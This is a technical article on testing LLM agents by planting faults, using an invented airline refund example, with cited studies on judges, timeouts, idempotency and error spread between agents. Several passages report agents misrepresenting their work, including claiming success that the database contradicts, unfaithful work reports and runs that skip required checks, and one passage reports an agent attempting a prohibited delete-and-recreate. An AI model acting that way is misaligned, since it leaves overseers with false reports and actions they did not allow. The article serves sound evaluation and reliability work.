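The model judges received the agent's answer and a reference text that only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They were not given the correct temperature, so they could not tell whether the answer's figure was for the right city. They also rejected most answers with or without the fault, so the fault could make little difference to the rejection rate. Word matching even reversed the effect, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

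People did no better with the same information. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed unanimously on 91. The validator could check 85 of the runs, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority label on 18. The correct tool replies supported the validator's verdict in 16 of these and the annotators' label in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and described a plausible result.

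A judge's errors shrink the measured effect in a predictable way if they are equally common with and without the fault. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a judge by its true positive rate, the share of bad results that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of good results that it flags by mistake. From these definitions it follows that

measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true difference.

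A judge that flags 70% of wrong runs and 20% of right ones would measure the invented example's 12-point difference as 6 points. A tester who has estimated both rates on runs with known outcomes can recover the true difference by dividing the measured difference by the gap between the rates, here 0.5. By this formula, the three judges, who measured a difference of 2.5 points, would have flagged wrong runs only about 11 points more often than right ones. But the correction is risky because a fault can change the judge's error rates. For DeepSeek-V3, the judges found 6.3 points fewer errors with the fault, while the validator found 32.6 points more. Estimating the rates separately for clean and faulty runs is safer.

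The 22-point figure is a poor guide to current agents. Most of the models were old by late 2026 (one is GPT-3.5-Turbo), and all the tools were simulations. Every agent also ran in the same harness (the software that passes calls and replies between model and tools), which did not tell the agents which arguments each tool expected. When Gurram supplied that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Each pair had only one run per condition, and the fault was always a single argument in the first call. The result about scoring is more likely to hold elsewhere, since a newer judge would also need the correct temperature to recognise a wrong one.

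### Choosing how to judge the outcome

Testers often compare the final state of the database with the state the task should have produced. For the airline, this would show whether the payments agent refunded £84 or £48.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four public tests of tool use. The official verdict was wrong in 92 of them, or 18.5%. The error rate ranged from 9.8% in the retail part of τ²-bench, a customer-service test that mainly checks the final database, to 30.5% in LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge. The tests had different tasks and partly different agents, so this is only a rough comparison of the two scoring methods.

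Eight of the 11 scoring errors on τ²-bench were good runs that failed on an overly strict check, and three were bad runs that passed. In one of the three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning either. The database had not changed, and the scoring did not explicitly require a return. A planted fault that stops an agent from acting could go undetected in the same way wherever the expected state is "no change".

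The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench score and found at least one breach of procedure, such as skipping a required tool, in 48 of them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results corrupt successes. If the payments agent refunds the right amount without opening the ticket record, the database will look correct, but the airline won't know whether the agent would catch the next wrong amount.

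Rules applied to the whole trace can catch a skipped check if someone has written a rule for it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted six types of fault in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, and none of the rules checked the reply.

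People can judge cases that no rule covers if they can see the correct tool replies, but they are slow. The experts in the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per run. At that speed, the 400 runs in the invented example would take about 72 hours.

Model judges are much faster, but many of them rely on the agent's own account of its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which the agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of five judges and five prompts exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Judges rated runs as more complete when the agent used words such as "successfully", whether or not it had succeeded. *Structural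 Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.433 for one judge on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and attributes the result to the judge being unable to inspect the database, which determines whether a run succeeded.

Pairs of clean and faulty runs can also test the judge itself. Mohammadi gave a judge model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault had left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so it had detected nothing. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the invented promises. It flagged one of the four promise sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

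A planted error is also hard to judge because the false value is usually in plain view, while the correct one may be far back in the record. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested this with 257 requests. They moved the source of the correct value past the point where the judge's input was cut off and left a wrong value visible. All four judges then tended to score the wrong value above the correct one. When another model read the full record and wrote down the expected value and its source, the judges' AUROC rose to at least 0.98. In a planted-fault test, the tester already knows the correct value and can give it to the judge.

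These methods work best in combination. At the airline, the payment record shows which refund the agent paid, a rule can check whether the agent opened the ticket record, and a model judge given the correct amount, £48, can check whether the email promises £84. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a similar test, in which a model judge assesses only what the state checks cannot and is not allowed to overrule a failed check. The test agreed with experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were good runs that it marked as failures. They designed this test themselves, so other developers may not reach the same accuracy.

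### When nothing spreads

If the false value crosses the boundary in none of the runs, the results still give an upper bound on p, the true chance of spread per run. The chance of seeing no spread in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. No spread in 60 runs is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 5%, or one run in 20. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, so estimating rarer events requires combining evidence across levels.

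Only runs in which the fault took effect count towards n. The bound applies to this fault on this kind of task and does not estimate how often the fare tool will go wrong in service.

The same uncertainty applies when a judge raises no false alarms in a test. For the 0 in 100 above, Mohammadi gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the false-alarm rate, slightly more than 3/n because the interval is two-sided. If 5% of real runs were faulty and the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

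Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a result without failures favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. With 520 clean results, a rate of 0.5% is about 14 times better supported than 1%, but a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times better supported than 0.1%. A more revealing test can give stronger evidence with far fewer runs. If a weak system would let a fault through 90% of the time and a strong one 10%, a single run without spread favours the strong system by nine to one. This is a good reason to work on making the fault believable before adding more runs.

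All these calculations assume independent runs. If the 60 runs consist of 12 tasks with five runs each, they contain less information, because an agent that handles a task well once is likely to do so again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m runs per task, the effective number of runs is

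n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found correlations on GAIA, a test of agents, that ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model. With a correlation of 0.30, 60 runs give only as much information as about 27 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 11%. With 0.77, they are equivalent to about 15, and the bound rises to about 20%. The tester cannot estimate ρ for spread from a test in which nothing spread, because every run had the same result. The cautious choice is to count the 12 tasks instead of the 60 runs, which gives a bound of 22%.

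Treating repeated runs as separate pairs also makes the interval in the paired comparison too narrow. The tester should first average the results for each task and then compare tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many related questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Gurram's pairs also reuse tasks across the seven models. The interval of 18.4 to 25.5 accounts for this because it was calculated by resampling whole tasks, but the McNemar test does not.

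Repeats are still useful because they reduce the variation within each task. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this variance matters only if the tester wants to generalise beyond the tasks in the test, as the airline surely does.

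Testers still need to repeat runs when they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each evaluation ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. At temperature zero, one agent's success rate varied between 18.2% and 21.4%. Its average was 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1, so a tester who lowered the temperature to get steadier results would have tested a much weaker agent.

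## Testing one tool call and one agent

The call-level test begins with an interrupted action. Suppose the payments agent asks its payment tool to refund £48, and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The agent sees the same timeout whether the tool never received the request, paid the £48 before its reply was lost, or is still processing the request and may pay a minute later.

Loud faults usually stop at the first call, but an interrupted action may not. The agent notices the timeout but can't tell from it where the passenger's money is. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a gap between the response channel, which carries the reply to the agent, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the outside system.

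*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) identifies three wrong reactions. If the agent repeats the request, the passenger may receive £96. If it assumes success, the passenger may receive nothing. If it tries to reverse the refund, it may take back £48 that the passenger never got. Waiting, looking up the payment or asking a person avoids these errors but leaves the refund open in the meantime.

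### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, but paying a refund is not. A service can make refunds safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique value that the client creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard that expired in April 2026, sets out how the service should respond. The service processes a request with a new key as usual. If the same request arrives again after the first has finished, the service returns the original result without acting again. If the first is still running, it returns a conflict error. It also rejects a reused key if the request's contents have changed, such as £84 instead of £48. Stripe, PayPal and other payment companies already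 use such keys.

An action ledger is a lasting record of the agent's actions, kept by the runtime, which is the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime that handles each action as follows:

1. The runtime checks that the agent has permission and reserves a ledger entry with an identifier for the action.
2. It marks the entry "in flight" and only then sends the request, with a key calculated from the identifier and the contents.
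3. When the reply arrives, it stores a sealed copy as evidence.
4. It marks the entry as complete.

If the agent requests a completed action again, the runtime returns the earlier outcome without sending anything. If the system crashes between steps 2 and 4, the entry is still marked "in flight" after the restart.

To reconcile such entries, the runtime looks for a stored reply and, if there is none, queries the outside service to find out whether the action took effect. If it did, the runtime can complete the entry. If it did not, the action still has to be done. If the query does not establish either, the entry remains unresolved.

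### Why preventing duplicates is not recovery

Xu tested the runtime with ten classes of fault, including crashes at different points in this sequence, lost or late replies, requests delivered twice, invalid permissions and failures to store the evidence. To keep the agent's choices constant, Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 cases in advance and replayed them in every version of the runtime. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A record at the target service, separate from the ledger, showed what had happened in each trial.

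On each platform, Xu compared versions of the runtime on 200 crashes and replayed requests. The full version never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so in 117 cases.

A follow-up experiment with lost and late replies suggests why the simpler versions did not fail every time. Those versions duplicated every alert and ticket update but no change of case status, because the target service allowed that change only from the expected earlier status and so rejected the second attempt. A tester who used only operations with such a check would find no duplicates even in an unprotected runtime.

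Xu then switched off reconciliation and left the ledger and keys in place. The runtime still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases where it had crashed just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, none of these cases remained ambiguous.

At the airline, the passenger would have received exactly one refund, so a test that counted refunds would pass. But the ledger entry would still read "in flight", so the payments agent could not close the case and the messages agent could not confirm the refund. An employee who found the open case might pay another £48 by hand, which the key would not prevent.

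A key can also help with recovery if the service stores its results, because the runtime can resend the request and receive the original result. Without reconciliation, Xu's runtime did not do this and reported any unfinished action as ambiguous.

When Xu removed the ledger and its related checks, the runtime recovered in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. In another comparison, none of the 170 completed actions had a final ledger entry.

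With these safeguards, the full runtime handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version on both platforms. It also did not complete an action without stored evidence, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The experiment covers one runtime and a target service that Xu controlled. The Linux trials reused the same inputs, so they add little independent evidence. No model was running during the trials, so the results do not show how an agent would react to the timeout.

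### What current agents do after a timeout

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine live models on similar faults in six simulated services, over 25,930 runs. The models were instructed to make every action happen exactly once. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. They usually looked up the result before trying again. When the request took effect 90 seconds late, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. Typically, the model looked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

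Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Consider two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the original request never takes effect, and in the other it does so after a delay of δ. Suppose the agent always completes the task in the first situation within a time T, which it can do only by sending the request again. Until the delayed effect becomes visible, every lookup gives the same answer in both situations, so the agent will also send the request again in the second. If lookups lag behind the true state by up to λ, there will be two effects whenever

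δ > T + λ.

Waiting before the lookup works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 39% to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, the share was only 84% even with an hour's wait.

Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made every operation accept one, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late effect caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or generated a new key for the retry.

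A tester should therefore inject at least three interruptions that look identical to the agent: one where the action never happens, one where it happens immediately, and one where it happens later. An agent that handles the first two correctly may still pay twice in the third.

The test should also use the real system's retry settings and instructions. When Li added client software that automatically retries failed calls, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicates occurred before the model saw any error. Removing the instruction to perform every action exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could have resolved.

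A lookup for the result can even do harm if it gives false reassurance. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of the affected runs and duplicated 13% of the actions. When a lookup was available, they relied on it and duplicated 28% or more of the actions.

The airline may not be able to add the missing safeguards itself. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, and developers may overlook it. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 74% carried at least one of four standard labels, one of which marks a tool as safe to repeat. None of the labels can specify an idempotency key or a way to look up an outcome, so the tester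 has to check each tool's documentation.

The agent's final report is a poor substitute for the outside system's records, because the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. The call-level result should therefore include the number of effects in the outside system, the state of the ledger and the agent's report.

### When the agent could have noticed

The agent-level test tracks the error through the rest of the run. It needs to show whether the agent adopted the error and, if so, whether the agent had already seen anything that contradicted it.

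*SSCBench* measured both of these in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The researchers planted four types of fault in five agent configurations, which used different language models with the same tools and instructions, producing 1,191 faulted runs. They used a task only if the configuration had first solved it without the fault. In every case, the agent had at least one ordinary way to discover the error before using it.

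They recorded three moments in each run:

- T_F is the step at which the false information reaches the agent.
- T_E is the step by which the agent has received enough trustworthy information to contradict it.
- T_S is the first step after T_F that depends on the affected fact, such as a message or a tool call that uses it. The agent may use the fact correctly or incorrectly, but merely looking it up does not count.

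The counterevidence is in time if T_E comes before T_S and late if T_E comes after. If the counterevidence never appears, T_E is infinite. The researchers chose the first use rather than the first mistake because runs without a mistake also have a first use, so they can classify all runs the same way.

Counterevidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, and the fault must not have altered it. It must concern the same booking or item in the same state, and it must be enough to contradict the error when combined with what the agent already knows. The agent's own notes do not count.

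| Planted fault | Where the counterevidence was | Runs that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Return date moved too early | Outbound flight in the same reply | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | Payment identifier in the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | Shop's product record | 47 of 58 |
| Success reported for a change that never happened | Reservation, if the agent read it again | 101 of 141 |

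These figures come from one run per case and model. The wrong return date had the highest adoption rate, even though the same reply always showed the outbound flight. The agent had to compare the two dates to notice the error, so showing an agent the right information is not always enough.

### The false confirmation

The fault in the last row is the false confirmation from the earlier travel example. Of the 101 runs that adopted this error, 17 had counterevidence before the first use, 27 had it only afterwards and 57 never had it. The results by model show how differently the agents behaved:

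| Model | In time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Runs that adopted the error, all models | 17 of 57 | 27 of 27 | 57 of 57 |

Every run without timely counterevidence adopted the error, compared with 30% of the runs that had it. This does not prove that the timing made the difference, because the agents decided whether to re-read the reservation. But the failures differ enough to need different remedies.

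DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the unchanged reservation. The remedy is to make such an agent check, for example by having the runtime read the record after every change and add the result to the reply. *Experience Rot* (2026) suggests how much a check can matter, though its agents also chose whether to check. They often changed records using an outdated method they had learned earlier. Of the 184 runs in which they did so without reading the record back, 183 failed, while 94 of the 97 runs with a read-back succeeded.

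GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw the unchanged reservation, but only after it had relied on the false confirmation. A general instruction to check might not help, since this agent already checks. The developer needs to make the check happen earlier, for example by holding back the message to the customer until the agent has read the record.

DeepSeek Flash usually re-read the reservation in time but often adopted the error anyway. It accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs that adopted the error despite timely counterevidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error only once. More checking would do little for DeepSeek Flash. It may need a clearer statement of the contradiction, or a runtime rule that stops it from continuing.

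*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested how to word such a statement in a related situation, where a guard had blocked an agent's change because the underlying record had since been modified. When the notice gave only a changed version number and a possibly outdated copy of the record, agents attempted the unsafe change again after 48.2% of blocks. When it identified a failed condition and included the current record, they did so after 5.2%.

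A small change to an agent's tools or instructions can invalidate an earlier test result. *SSCBench* reran 115 of the false-confirmation cases on four of the models after removing a cue to re-read the reservation. The agent re-read it in 18 runs, down from 61, and never before first using the false confirmation. It adopted the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76.

A single run is not enough to classify an agent either. When three of the models were run repeatedly on the same cases, the timing of the counterevidence (early, late or absent) differed between runs in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs.

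### Finding the first error in the record

To choose between these remedies, the tester has to know at which step the agent first relied on the error. Automated judges located this step poorly. The researchers tested seven judging methods against labels that human reviewers had agreed on, using 88 runs in which the agent had adopted an error. The best method found the exact step in 45 runs (51%). It was a version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, adapted to receive a description of the planted error.

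Accuracy depended on whether counterevidence appeared in time. The adapted AgentRx found the exact step in 61% of the runs where it did, but in only 9% of those where counterevidence never appeared. It also identified only 9% of the runs without counterevidence as adoptions. The record of such a run contains no contradiction, so it looks much like an ordinary success. These runs were also the largest group of failures after a false confirmation.

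The same judge also often made the opposite mistake, reporting adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received the fault but not adopted it. It apparently treated the presence of an error as a sign that the agent had relied on the error.

The study's own procedure worked much better, finding the exact step in 75 of the 88 runs. It first listed every later mention of the affected fact, without marking the value as right or wrong, and then used the description of the fault to classify each mention. The tester can use the same method because the tester knows the planted value, the correct value and the sources of counterevidence before the run.

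### Changing course and repairing the damage

An agent that has relied on an error may later stop believing it. In 26 of the 27 runs with late counterevidence, the agent no longer endorsed the false confirmation at the end. A test that checked only the agent's last statement would count these runs as recoveries, although each agent had already used the false information in a message or an action. Of the 17 agents that had seen the counterevidence in time but adopted the error anyway, 14 still endorsed the error at the end.

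An agent can notice an error and still fail to repair it. In a small experiment in *EnvOS* (2026), a clinic's computer system altered an entry after accepting it from the agent. The agent noticed the change in all ten runs. It recovered in all seven runs where it could still edit the entry, but in none of the three where it had already submitted it. In those three, it tried to delete and recreate the entry, which the rules prohibited, although it could have reported the problem. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why the tester should check separately whether the agent notices an error and whether it repairs it.

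Repairing errors also takes work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined cases in which users had to deal with an agent's inaccurate report, which took an average of 4.29 user messages and 35 tool calls per case. In one case, a wrong count of unfinished tasks had entered a project file, so the agent had to correct the file and deliver the new version.

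### What to pass to the next level

Other agents act on the records and messages that an agent leaves behind. A pass or fail does not contain these, so the tester should save the state of the outside system, the shared database and every message to another agent. For the airline, the results could include these:

| How the run ended | Outside system | Shared database | Messages to the coordinating agent |
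|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation caught before use | Old flight | Old flight | "The change failed" |
| Caught after use and corrected | Old flight | Old flight | "The change worked", then "The change failed" |
| Never caught | Old flight | New flight | "The change worked" |
| Refund paid twice | Two refunds of £48 | One refund of £48 | "Refund complete" |
| Refund unresolved | One refund of £48 | Refund pending | "Outcome unknown" |

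The first two runs end with identical records, but in the second the coordinating agent may already have asked the messages agent to send the new itinerary. The unresolved refund would pass a test for duplicates, but it could still lead another agent or an employee to pay again.

The tester should also save the agent's notes and summaries. *Always-On Agents* points out that correcting a fact rarely leads a system to re-examine what it derived from the old value. The reservations agent might restore the original flight in the database but leave the wrong one in its summary. The next agent to read that summary would receive the error even though the database was correct.

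## Testing several agents that work together

Suppose the airline's reservations agent never catches the false confirmation. The passenger is still booked on the old flight, but the shared database shows the new one. The workflow-level test starts from a record like this. The tester lets the other agents work from it, follows the error through their messages and actions, and compares each run with one that has no error.

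### How an error gains support

The wrong flight can come to seem confirmed in three steps. First, the coordinating agent quotes it when asking the payments agent to settle the fare. The payments agent then calculates the fare difference for that flight, perhaps without naming it in its reply. Finally, the coordinating agent asks the messages agent to check the itinerary, and the messages agent finds the flight in the shared database and confirms it. Two agents now appear to agree about the flight, although both statements come from a single false reply by the booking tool.

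In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having adopted an error if its output states or implies the error, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. By this definition, the payments agent has adopted the wrong flight even if its reply never names that flight. The tester can detect this reliance by comparing the fare difference with the one in the clean run.

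*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and reports a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and an action based on that belief followed. In 26 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, so a tester who looked only at the outcome could have blamed the wrong fault.

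Confirmation is the most misleading step because agreement between sources looks like evidence even when they all depend on one source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice this dependence. It gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented facts. The pages in each set repeated the same value, but their citations led back to a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the value as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. These five also accepted at least 79% of the control cases, which had independent sources, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates.

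A model can also judge a source correctly and then pass on a misleading summary. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it judged 97 of the 100 weak-source cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3. GPT-4o is an old model, but a tester can easily repeat the comparison with a current one. At the airline, the reservations agent could add a field to its message stating that it took the new flight from the booking tool's reply and has not reread the reservation.

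*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether two statements are independent. The tester traces each statement to its original sources. Each must have at least one acceptable source, and the two must have none in common. The two statements about the passenger's flight fail this test because both lead back to the booking tool's reply. Reading the reservation itself would provide an independent check.

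Removing the agent that introduced an error may not stop it from spreading. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the agent that supplied it had left. In some runs, the tester should therefore correct the source partway through and check whether the other agents drop the error.

### Noticing, repairing and finishing

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted a wide range of faults at this level. Their study, which appeared in February, covers 15 fault types and three ways of planting them:

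| Method | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Changing a prompt | Ambiguous role, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
| Rewriting an agent's output or history | Impossible plan, missing key information, lost memory, overcompressed context, invented fact, wrong tool, wrong value in a tool call, malformed tool call |
| Rerouting a message | Return to the sender, many copies, delivery to unrelated agents |

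The tests covered three systems, each on a different kind of task. MetaGPT passes programming tasks along a line of specialised agents that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents checks the answers and can send them for correction. In Camel, one agent plays a user and another plays an assistant, and together they work through online shopping tasks.

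The main measure, the robustness score, is the share of tasks solved in the clean run that the system still solves with the fault. Three further measures describe what happened during the run:

- The occurrence rate is the share of faulty runs in which the system reacts to the fault.
- The local success rate is the share of those reactions that repair the fault.
- The final success rate is the share of runs with a reaction that complete the whole task.

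Suppose the airline plants a wrong refund in 100 runs. An agent reacts in 80 of them, so the occurrence rate is 80%. The reaction corrects the amount in 60 of those 80, a local success rate of 75%, and the whole case is handled correctly in 48 of the 80, a final success rate of 60%. The final rate could be lower than the local rate because the payments agent sometimes corrected the amount only after the messages agent had emailed the passenger.

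Jia and colleagues found a similar gap for faulty tool calls. Retries and similar mechanisms repaired every fault they reacted to, but final success was as low as about 61%. Some of this gap may be variation between runs, because each task ran only once per condition. Such variation matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks in clean runs.

The occurrence rate also needs a stricter definition. Jia and colleagues report a rate of 100% for blind trust, a fault in which an agent is instructed to accept another agent's work without checking it. They reason that a changed prompt always triggers some prompt-level response. But neither MetaGPT nor Camel still completed any task under this fault, so the rate doesn't show whether the agents noticed a problem. A tester could instead count only runs in which an agent questions the value, looks it up again or reports a problem.

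Each system's design seems to have affected which faults it survived. When the plan was impossible, MetaGPT still completed 44% of its tasks using DeepSeek-V3 and 56% using GPT-5, while Table-Critic, which can revise its work, completed over 89% with either model. When key information went missing, MetaGPT still completed over 90% because its agents could find the information in their shared pool. Camel, which has no shared pool, completed about 67%. The systems worked on different tasks, so their designs may not account for the whole difference.

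When MetaGPT's software misrouted or duplicated messages, the system still completed over 93% of its tasks. The software filters out duplicates before an agent reads them. Jia and colleagues could not plant these faults in the other two systems. With contradictory or vague instructions, MetaGPT completed at most 14% of its tasks. But this is weak evidence that faults spread between agents, because the agents may be unable to work out the expected answer from an instruction that has lost its meaning.

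In a test of Table-Critic, researchers planted errors in the answering agent's reasoning and told the checking agent to trust that agent unconditionally. The system still solved 70.61% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.32% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and sent the answers for correction.

These are 2025-era models, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The figures also don't show that GPT-5 was worse at finding errors, since its prompt told it not to look for them. A tester can separate obedience from error detection with four sets of runs: a clean set, one with only the instruction changed, one with only the reasoning changed, and one with both changed. If the checking agent catches the errors except when it is told to trust them, the developer needs to protect the agent's prompt, and a more capable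 model might not help.

### Lost and damaged messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the messages between agents. Their October study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. In the main experiment, they dropped, delayed, replaced or damaged messages. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure.

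Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when the content of a message was wrong. None of the recorded failures was silent when a worker's evidence never arrived, because the next agent was left waiting for it.

In this study, a run can count as a failure even when its final answer is correct. In one run on a discussion forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the checking agent accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run failed because the task also required the evidence. A tester should report wrong outcomes and missing evidence separately, or readers may mistake the 80.2% for a rate of wrong answers.

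The agents' topology, the pattern of who receives whose output, made a large difference:

| Topology | How the worker's evidence reaches the decision | Success with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | Through a supervisor, which also decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through a verifier and also directly | 53.0% |

The flat system is the sequential system with a second path that carries the worker's evidence as it was before the fault. This path raised success over the sequential system by 66.5 percentage points when the message to the verifier was lost, and by 42.3 points when that message was corrupted. But when the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the gain was less than 0.7 points, because both paths then depended on the same missing or wrong information.

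The overall figure of 53.0% therefore depends on where the researchers introduced faults. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, which is where the second path helps. A test with more early faults would have shown a smaller advantage.

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the topology with changing the model, using 1,408 cases that they had run in every combination. Switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. A better model cannot use evidence that never reaches it, but it might notice more of the damaged messages. The comparison included only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models could do better.

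The second path mainly prevented visible failures. In the runs with complete records, it cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, which was over half of the remaining failures. After adding a second path, the airline should repeat the test with incomplete and subtly wrong messages, because a test that only drops messages would make the system look safer than it is.

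Agents can sometimes replace lost information later in the task. In 110 runs of the website administration tasks, a tool's result failed to arrive. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the loss came at the final handover of evidence, no agent made another tool call. Testers should try the same fault both during the work and at the handover, since an agent that recovers from a loss during the work may have no chance to recover from one at the handover.

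A further experiment added protection that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. When only the first handover was faulty, this raised the sequential system's successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When the fault also affected the newly fetched evidence, all 18 runs failed. The flat system completed all 18 runs in both conditions, even without the protection, but failed every run when the fault reached all of its paths.

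For the airline, this means a second path must lead to a different source. If the messages agent reads the refund amount in both the payments agent's message and the shared database, it sees the same number twice, because the payments agent wrote both. Reading the ticket record would let it calculate the correct £48 itself. To test this, the tester can plant the £84 in the payments agent's output and check whether the messages agent uses the ticket record to correct it.

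A system can reach a correct final answer even when its agents make errors along the way. In one set of faulty runs, the flat system completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence before the decision. At the airline, such an error could still do damage if the agent saved the incorrect evidence in the shared memory, where another workflow might read it.

### Predicting whether an error will grow

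Testing every fault in every topology would take far too many runs, so a formula that predicts spread would be useful. Xie and colleagues propose one that resembles models of infectious disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error in round t. In the next round, this probability is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

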